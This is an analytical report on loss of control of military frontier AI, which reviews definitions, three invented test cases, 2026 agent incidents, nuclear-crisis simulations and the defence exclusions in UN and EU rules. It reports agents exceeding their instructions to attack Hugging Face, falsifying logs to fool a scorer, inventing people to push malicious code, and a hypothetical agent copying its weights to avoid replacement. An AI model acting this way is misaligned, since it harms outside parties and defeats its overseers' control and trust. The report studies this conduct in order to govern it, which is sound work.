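# Loss of control of military AI: which international forum is responsible

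## What loss of control means in military AI, and which forums exist

Loss of control of military AI occurs when the people responsible for an AI system in an armed force or a defence ministry can no longer direct, correct or stop it. The worry goes back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, but it became practical when armed forces began to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. These models produce text and code, and when run as agents they can also take a goal in ordinary language, break it into steps and work through the steps with software tools. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly in an expert group in Geneva, and governments have built separate institutions for the dangers of civilian AI. It is unsettled which of these bodies, if any, is responsible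 for dealing with a military model that its operators cannot stop.

### The terms

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares the definitions in use and finds that they overlap but differ too much to yield a common one. Much of the disagreement is about how severe the outcome must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets a high threshold, requiring that one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

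*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, instead defines loss of control from the operator's position, as the point at which a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent or constrain the unwanted outcome, or return the system to a safe state. This fits a military chain of command fairly well, because someone has authorised what the system may do and someone is on duty while it operates. The paper also cites a much looser definition from a US Senate bill of September 2025, which lists systems that behave contrary to instruction or operate beyond their intended scope. Read literally, the bill's definition includes many ordinary software failures.

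The definition in the opening sentence is close to the operator's version. It does not require loss of control to be catastrophic or permanent, so severity needs a separate scale. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises one proposed by Apollo Research. "Deviation" covers events that cause harm but not national-level consequences. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

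One possible cause of loss of control is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and operators did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. First, the developers may train the system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. Second, the system may draw the wrong general lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the original spot. Similarly, a military planning agent whose training exercises rewarded it for disrupting enemy networks might keep doing so in a crisis in which its operators want nothing disrupted.

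Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without permission. Besides copying itself, the system must obtain hardware to run on, which may mean getting past a cloud provider's identity checks, and then keep its access to that hardware.

Uncontrolled escalation describes a conflict rather than a machine. The conflict intensifies through AI advice or action, either faster than human leaders intended or against their intentions. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on a distinction that Bengio and others draw between an active form, in which an AI system undermines human control, and a passive form, in which people stop exercising control, for instance because they rely on the system for every decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confines its main discussion to the active form, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus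 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both. The passive form is probably the more familiar danger in a headquarters where officers approve machine recommendations in seconds.

Loss of control is distinct from ordinary malfunction, misuse and unlawful targeting. An ordinary malfunction is a failure to do the task, as when a model invents a radar contact or a drone loses its radio link. A misaligned system, by contrast, may do something very well that nobody asked for. The boundary between malfunction and misalignment is blurry in practice, and the useful check is whether the operator's correction works afterwards. Misuse is a human choice, as when an officer tells the system to do something forbidden and it complies. If someone instructs a system to escape control, misuse is the cause and loss of control the result. Unlawful targeting can occur without loss of control,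 since a commander in full control of a weapon can order it to strike a hospital. Loss of control can also occur without unlawful targeting, because a system that nobody can stop may never hurt a civilian.

Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some who consider human extinction a plausible outcome and others who expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, though it treats that finding as a reason to keep monitoring the capabilities that would enable them. The question of which forum is responsible matters even without the extreme scenarios, because an incident well short of "strict" loss of control could still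 be very serious if it happened inside a military network during a crisis.

### What frontier models do in defence

Most of the public detail comes from the United States. Its defence department offers staff commercial models through a portal called GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Google's Gemini was already on the portal when *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of the other two models on 31 August. The department also uses frontier models for classified work. In September it was about to move all of that work off Anthropic's models, and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

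Much of the work seems to be office work with higher stakes. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and another that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. In logistics, officials quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) want predictive software to spot shortages early, because some weapon parts take two to five years to procure and deliver.

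Other projects are closer to combat. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the ten include tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey covers AI in general, so it does not show how many of these tools contain a frontier model.

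Most reported military uses of frontier models are not weapons. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. A decision-support system, such as a tool that summarises intelligence or ranks possible targets, informs or advises a commander and does not itself fire anything. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Most" is a judgement based on the kinds of use that officials and companies have made public, not a count, and secret programmes could look different.

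AI systems that are not weapons can also be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the risk depends partly on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A cyber agent on a military network may have broad access and permissions among critical systems. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) argues that each new ability of such agents, such as interpreting goals, planning in many steps or coordinating with other agents, creates a way of losing control that does not exist in traditional military automation. This slightly overstates the difference, since crews over-trusted automated air defences long before language models existed. But an agent with the right permissions can revise its own task list or connect to a server that its instructions never mentioned, which an air-defence missile cannot do.

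### Three test cases

The following cases are invented. They are deliberately undramatic, because a rule that applies only after a city has been destroyed would be of little use.

**The agent that exceeds its orders.** A military cyber unit tells an agent to map the computer network of a hostile air-defence brigade. The agent may look and copy but must not change anything. One route into the network runs through a telephone company in a neutral country, so the agent breaks into the company's systems, switches off a logging tool that slows it down, and cuts telephone service in two towns. It leaves all this out of its progress report. Eleven hours later the company complains, the duty officer works out what has happened, and the unit ends the run. The agent was misaligned, and on Apollo's scale this is a deviation. If the unit had tried to end the run and failed, it would be loss of control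 in the full sense. Some rules may apply to only one of these two versions.

**The agent that copies itself outside its network.** A defence ministry uses an agent to plan deliveries on a restricted network with a single link to a commercial cloud provider. The ministry schedules a date to replace the agent with a competitor's model. Before then, the agent sends its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a store of supply data through the link to servers abroad, and starts a copy of itself there. The ministry shuts down the original on time, but the copy keeps running in another state's territory, producing delivery plans that nobody reads. The copy causes no casualties and damages no buildings, but the ministry cannot switch it off.

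Two military AI systems can escalate a crisis even when both follow their instructions. In a hypothetical case, two rival states each use a decision-support system with the same instructions: flag signs of an attack and propose readiness measures. During an exercise, one state moves fuel trucks to an airfield. The other state's system rates this as possible preparation for a strike and proposes dispersing aircraft, and an officer approves within four minutes. The first state's system then detects aircraft leaving their bases and proposes a higher alert for missile units, which another officer approves. After ninety minutes, both states are at a level of readiness that neither head of government asked for, and each has real evidence that the other is preparing for war.

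The escalation case does not require misalignment. Both systems follow their instructions, humans approve every step, and either government could switch off its own system at any moment. But neither government alone can control how the two systems react to each other, so the case meets the definition of uncontrolled escalation but fits that of loss of control poorly. Making both systems perfectly obedient would not prevent it. Governments take the danger seriously. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report on five regional consultations held in 2025, records repeated concern about escalation, including between nuclear-armed states.

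### What the law of war regulates

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, aims to limit suffering in war, so its central rules govern attacks, meaning one side's use of violence against the other. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to verify the target and take feasible steps to spare civilians. A lawyer applying these rules therefore examines the target, the expected effects and what the commander knew, and considers the software's inner workings only as far as they bear on those. IHL also imposes other duties, such as reviewing new weapons, and Pearson argues in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that it makes human judgement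 mandatory for any technology of war, though some states dispute this reading. But neither a copied model on a rented server nor a raised alert level is in itself an attack. Most of IHL also applies only once an armed conflict exists, and in the escalation case the aim is to prevent one.

### The forums

The main forums that might be responsible for the subject differ widely in what they can do. Much of the detail below comes from *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

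| Body | Members | Subject | Decision rule | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) | 128 states parties | LAWS | Consensus | A new protocol would bind states that join it; the GGE's drafts bind nobody |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | LAWS and, separately, AI in the military domain | Majority vote | Recommendations |
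| UN Security Council | 15 states | Threats to international peace | Nine votes and no veto | Can bind all UN members; its 2025 debate on AI did not aim at a decision |
| Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits | Participating states, with industry and civil society | Military AI in general | Each state chooses whether to endorse | None |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Endorsing states, led by the US | Military AI and autonomy | Each state chooses whether to endorse | None |
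| UN Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Non-military AI | Reports and discussion | None |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | 27 states; companies that sign the code | Civilian AI, including loss of control of general-purpose models | EU legislation; voluntary signature of the code | The act binds, with an exemption for defence; the code is voluntary |

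The forums that most easily produce a text are those whose texts are not binding. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed its resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. The resolution committed states to three days of informal talks. A CCW protocol would carry more weight, but any single party can block it under the consensus rule. The United States and China both refused to sign the voluntary declaration of the February 2026 REAIM summit, as Pearson notes, and theirs are the military models that matter most.

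Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation within the UN between the governance of military AI and that of civilian AI. Not every civilian body that examines advanced models puts loss of control first. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that South Korea's AI safety institute has the risk in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

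### The claimed gap

Together, these mandates suggest the hypothesis that no international forum is responsible for loss of control of a military frontier model, because the forums that deal with military AI regulate weapons and attacks, and the forums that deal with loss of control leave out military use. Pearson supports part of this, writing that the broader AI frameworks have largely sidestepped the military domain. *The Controllability Trap* supports another part, arguing that current frameworks have no mechanisms for detecting, measuring or responding to the failures of military agents.

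There is already some evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. States told the UN secretary-general in 2025 that they feared loss of human control and unintended escalation from military AI, and members of the Security Council discussed loss of control that September. But the hypothesis is about duties, and discussion alone does not create a duty. A counterexample would be a rule that applies to the system in one of the three cases, obliges somebody to prevent, stop or report what went wrong, and is accepted by the states that run such systems. The answer may differ between cases, since a rule could cover the agent that breaks into a telephone company but not the copy abroad or the two obedient systems.

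## Evidence on whether frontier models exceed their instructions or escalate conflicts

The need for a rule on the three invented cases depends partly on whether real frontier models behave like the systems in them. The evidence is uneven. Agents have exceeded their instructions in real incidents that affected outside companies and people. The evidence on self-copying comes mostly from tests of separate skills, and the evidence on crisis escalation comes from simulations whose meaning researchers dispute. None of the studies and incidents below comes from an armed force.

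### The agent that exceeds its orders

The best-documented incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a collection of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, OpenAI gave an agent a program with a known weakness and instructed it to use only that weakness to extract a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's infrastructure. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens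 of the company's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for its messaging platform.

No human ordered the attack. The instructions restricted each agent to one weakness in one program, and the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) show that they recognised Hugging Face was out of bounds. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in anyway. OpenAI describes one agent pausing over the harm to a real company's infrastructure, and another then posting "GO" and setting a six-minute deadline. An armed force that ran many agents at once would have to worry about agents giving each other orders from outside the chain of command.

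Impossible exercises seem to have triggered much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Many agents had already found a dishonest way to get the secret string, but they inferred that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, though it also describes much reasoning about the scorer. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score rather than demonstrate the skill OpenAI wanted to measure. They were also wrong about OpenAI's scorer, which never checked how an agent had obtained the string, so the attack could not have improved any agent's result.

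For some days OpenAI had lost control in practice, because nobody with the authority to intervene understood what was happening. Agents had used an earlier message board since May. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what it meant. Their repairs incidentally wiped the earlier board, and by 8 July the agents had a new one. Activity peaked on 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July. OpenAI then began to stop the test runs and quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the activity. Once OpenAI deliberately tried to correct the problem, it apparently succeeded. The incident is therefore closer to the milder version of the first test case, in which the duty officer finds out late and ends the run, than to the version in which the officer tries to end it and fails.

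The invented cyber agent also left its intrusion out of its progress report. The closest parallel here is tampering with records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset expressed clear interest in altering the transcripts of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained a falsified entry. The falsified entries they found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Wherever the agents explained themselves, their aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. A commander who relied on an agent's own log could still be misled by falsified entries, whoever the agent meant to deceive.

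Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, although OpenAI could redact non-public information. The main weakness of their work is that they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. They did this because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it. They caught the reading agents in a number of errors and could not rule out that they were dishonest. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the descriptions of what particular agents had in mind.

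The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a smaller incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran one cyber exercise 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

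Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. The actions occurred in roughly one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and none of the other five models' 44 runs. These rates are less precise than they look because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, and AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity.

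The testers had created unusual conditions, which is a fair reason not to read much into either incident. Both organisations had switched off filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI had allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, it had also set up the task incorrectly, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the internet was part of a fictional exercise. It sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

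Faulty set-up does not explain every incident, because in some of AISI's runs the agent went outside the limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended. The conditions are also less unusual for an armed force than for the public. A military cyber unit wants its agent to attack software, so it would probably also run the agent without the filters. Some of its targets will be unreachable by the permitted route, and some of its orders will be badly worded. Applying these incidents to the telephone company in the first test case requires an inference, but a fairly small one.

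It remains unclear how common such behaviour is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 cases in which an agent built by one of the large AI companies did something its user had not wanted, escaped from a test set-up or fabricated its results. Nobody knows how many runs passed without incident. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and so does *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the outside investigators. That seems right about what agents can do, but the attack is little evidence of how often they will do it.

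### The agent that copies itself outside its network

The second test case needs a model that can copy itself and does so without being asked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) tested frontier models on some of the skills needed for self-replication, and their success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that success in a controlled test does not show that a model could replicate under real-world conditions.

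A high average score on component tests does not settle much about whether a model can replicate itself from start to finish. If replication took four steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, and one that a model almost always fails, such as keeping a paid server running for months, would lower the figure much further. But replication has to succeed only once, and a model that can retry easily has many chances.

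The incidents of July 2026 bear only indirectly on this case. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and OpenAI has since tightened access to model weights. But the published accounts mainly describe agents seeking credentials, data and information about a scorer, rather than a model moving its own weights. AISI says none of its agents tried to break out of their sealed environment.

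The agents' work did persist. On OpenAI's message board, agents left notes and tools that others picked up, and the project continued after many of the runs that contributed to it had ended. AISI's agents did something similar in public, where one left an offer to collaborate with any other agent working on the same exercise. This is much less than autonomous replication, because each new agent ran on hardware that its operator had provided. However, even if a defence ministry completely shut down one agent, its project might not end, because the next agent the ministry started could read the first one's notes and resume the work.

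The hypothetical logistics agent copies itself because the ministry plans to replace it. The agents at OpenAI and AISI were trying to pass exercises, so neither incident tests whether a model is inclined to copy itself to avoid being replaced. The second case is therefore the most speculative of the three.

### Two obedient systems in a crisis

Simulations are almost the only evidence about escalation. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that each simulation lasted 14 days and began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The models chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. Every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over a whole simulation, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. The models rarely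 used nuclear weapons. They are now long out of date, so the study matters mainly for its design, which others have refined or criticized.

Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, built a more elaborate game for *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline.

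In 95% of the games at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and in 76% at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it deliberately only once. The models never used any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

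King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to nuclear threats, whereas most press coverage applied it to nuclear use. Payne gives 95% for both, with the figure for threats based on games in which both sides made nuclear signals. The figure for use may overstate the share of games with a nuclear detonation, because Payne places all the actions on one scale, where tactical use begins at 450 and a threat of strategic strikes stands at 850. A side that jumped straight to the threat would apparently pass the threshold for use without firing a nuclear weapon. However, the models did choose actual nuclear strikes in several of the games that Payne quotes.

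For the third test case, the most useful result is that escalation depended heavily on which models played each other. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game reached a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and ended after 16 turns. The game between Claude and GPT-5.2 fell in between. One game per pairing is very little evidence, but if the pattern holds, neither state could establish that its system was safe by testing it alone. GPT-5.2's typical peak also rose with deadlines, from nuclear signalling in games without one to above the level of a strategic threat in games with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate time pressure from the scenarios' other features, because he built the deadlines into particular scenarios.

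A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked models for advice instead of staging a game. It used 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about a crisis or conflict. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, put every version of each scenario to eight models five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the model had to pick one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. Together, the two nuclear options ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

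The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers, and each game gives the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A player with a constant 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games of that length, and at least one of two such players would do so in about 48%. The remaining gap between 48% and Payne's 95% is large, and presumably comes from the models' reactions to each other and from the way Payne set up the crises.

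Jensen and colleagues also found that the advice was unstable. When they asked a model the same crisis question five times with the options reordered, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The advice also differed by country. Across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States, though the researchers point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

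There is also evidence of restraint. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) offered models a choice between negotiating, matching the opponent and escalating. Across three English-language scenarios, they chose to escalate once in more than 700 valid decisions. The paper attributes this to words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy", which it says prompt a model to act like a responsible official. If so, models might behave differently when a scenario is worded differently.

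### What the simulations prove

Critics of these studies argue that the set-up produces the escalation, and some of Payne's own quotations support this. In one scenario, Payne told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. Payne also gave the fictional leaders personalities, including a high tolerance for risk, and every game had a winner, which gave players little reason to make concessions. King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, Payne's own summary, partly answers this by noting that the models were also reminded how devastating nuclear war would be, which makes the prompts less one-sided but does not remove the incentive to win.

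Role-play can also change whether a model answers at all. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two fictional countries compete for a resource, only one of them has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game. Several of the nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision became a move in an academic game. Games may therefore reveal behaviour that caution would suppress in a real adviser. The finding is at least as much a reason to distrust refusals as a safeguard, because military staffs also write scenarios with invented countries and lists of options, and a user who wanted an answer could easily phrase a real question as an exercise.

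To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's game sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that model knew this was an accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents could only escalate, by one to three steps, with a probability of 5% to 15% for each nuclear-level action. Accidents caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less escalatory action, yet Payne writes at one point that the model "proved willing" to escalate to strategic nuclear war. The post is right about that sentence, and accidents may also have carried some games past the tactical threshold. But they cannot explain the whole result, because in one of those two games GPT-5.2 had already chosen a campaign of multiple tactical nuclear strikes.

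Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues have a human comparison, which would settle some of this. Payne compares his models with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but no one has run his 21 games with human players. The skyresearch blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* contrasts this with earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who had 214 national security experts play the same scenarios as the models. The post also speculates about Payne's timing and motives, which has no bearing on the data, but its point about the missing human comparison is sound. Lamparth and colleagues found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but their scenario, a crisis between the United States and China, had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show how often human players would use nuclear weapons.

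The effect of having no real stakes is harder to assess. Human players may be bolder in a wargame because they know that nobody will die. A language model receives text in either case, and a simulated briefing could look almost identical to a real one. That makes simulations somewhat more informative about models than about people, provided the model does not detect that it is in a test. AISI was uncertain what its agents took to be real, which suggests that researchers cannot yet check this reliably.

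Nobody in the debate proposes to let a language model launch missiles. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that he is concerned about the models' growing part in advising human strategists. Yet none of the studies includes an officer between the model and the decision. In the third test case, two officers approve proposals within minutes. A cautious officer might stop the escalation at the first step, or a tired one might speed it up. Jensen and colleagues list such human–machine studies, and a human baseline, as work still to do. For now the simulations support only the limited claim that models can escalate without disobeying anyone, and that how far they go depends heavily on the wording, the deadline and the opponent. They do not support a numerical estimate of the risk in a real crisis.

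### Classified military use

None of these studies or incidents involved a classified military deployment, so they cannot show how often a military model exceeds its orders, whether one has ever tried to copy itself, or whether an officer has raised an alert level on a model's advice. Public accounts of classified use tend to cover who has access to a model, not how it behaves. For example, the timeline by skyresearch reports second-hand that Claude was on classified networks during the US operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, but it does not describe anything the model did.

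Little can be inferred from this silence. A military model may run under tighter restrictions than OpenAI's test agents did, and Jensen and colleagues warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested. But OpenAI took more than a week to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, even with full access to its own logs. An armed force that discovered something similar on a classified network would have strong reasons not to publish it.

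## How civilian AI rules exclude defence

A scope clause sets out which systems, users and purposes a law or mandate covers. It can exclude defence in three ways. It can exclude a user, so that the armed forces are exempt whatever they do with the software. It can exclude a purpose, so that planning munitions deliveries is exempt even when a private contractor does it. Or it can exclude a product, such as missiles, regardless of who owns it.

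The choice of clause matters most for software with both military and civilian uses. The logistics agent in the second test case belongs to a ministry, but it might plan deliveries of ammunition one week and blankets for flooded towns the next. The company that supplies its model may also sell that model to supermarkets. A clause based on the user would exempt the agent completely. A clause based on purpose would exempt it for the ammunition but not for the blankets, and a clause that listed weapons would not exempt it at all.

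### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise existing research in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days. Their founding document, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325, limits the activities of both to "the non-military domain". The restriction is based on purpose, and the resolution makes no special provision for software that has both civilian and military uses.

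Negotiators tightened this wording over successive revisions. In June 2025 the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) used "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the two bodies. The third revision, of 24 June, added that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth, of 17 July, extended the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do, and the Assembly adopted that version. Under the third revision, the Panel could have argued that a resolution with a civilian focus did not forbid it to look at a military incident, but the adopted wording makes that argument much harder.

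It may just be possible for the Panel and the Dialogue to consider military AI, because the limit to non-military AI appears in the resolution's preamble, which normally gives background, and not in the numbered paragraphs that set the two bodies' tasks. In those paragraphs, the Panel's task is to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and the Dialogue's agenda includes human oversight, with no exception for military AI. A lawyer could claim that the preamble only guides how to read these paragraphs, but the Panel treats the limit as binding.

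The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the Panel's first report. It came out in July, and parts of it describe problems like those in the three test cases. The Panel finds that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that nothing guarantees that agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel also warns that testing agents one at a time cannot reveal the risks that emerge when several interact, which is the difficulty in the escalation case. The journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, summed up one of the report's main findings at the launch as "control is not guaranteed", according to a United Nations transcript. She also described the report as the minimum that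 all the members could agree on.

Section 4.2 of the report excludes military applications of AI and autonomous weapons, citing resolution 79/325 as the reason. It also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. The Panel may therefore study whether a model would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether the same model would help an army do so. This distinction is scientifically odd, because the model's capabilities are the same in both cases.

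The UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI is also limited to one domain. Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military systems from design to decommissioning but "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". On paper, the two resolutions together cover both domains, but a frontier model usually starts in the civilian domain and ends up in the military one. Neither resolution would cover the whole of an investigation that traced a military agent's misbehaviour back to the civilian training of its base model.

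If the exclusion were removed, the Panel could collect evidence about military agents and the Dialogue could discuss it, but nobody would have to act as a result. Neither body sets or enforces rules, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The Assembly can reconsider both bodies' terms of reference in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, and the Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks that member states set.

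### The EU, the Council of Europe and the national institutes

The EU AI Act is binding, so its exclusions matter more. Article 2 makes exclusions by user (private individuals who use AI for purely personal activities), by product (many systems under open-source licences) and by purpose (AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes"). The defence exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors and ministries equally.

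This exemption is wider than the one the European Commission first proposed. According to ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, the proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and a compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, added national security. The final version also attaches the exemption to each use of a system "with or without modification", so the developer's original intention no longer matters much. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, makes this explicit for dual use. In the text that the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, if one party sells a system for civilian purposes and another then uses it for defence, that use falls outside the act. The European Commission's summary describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national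 security purposes, which makes the exclusion sound narrower than it is.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A supplier that sells the same system to a defence ministry and to hospitals still has its duties under the act towards the hospitals. Under Recital 24, a military system also falls under the act if its owner uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily.

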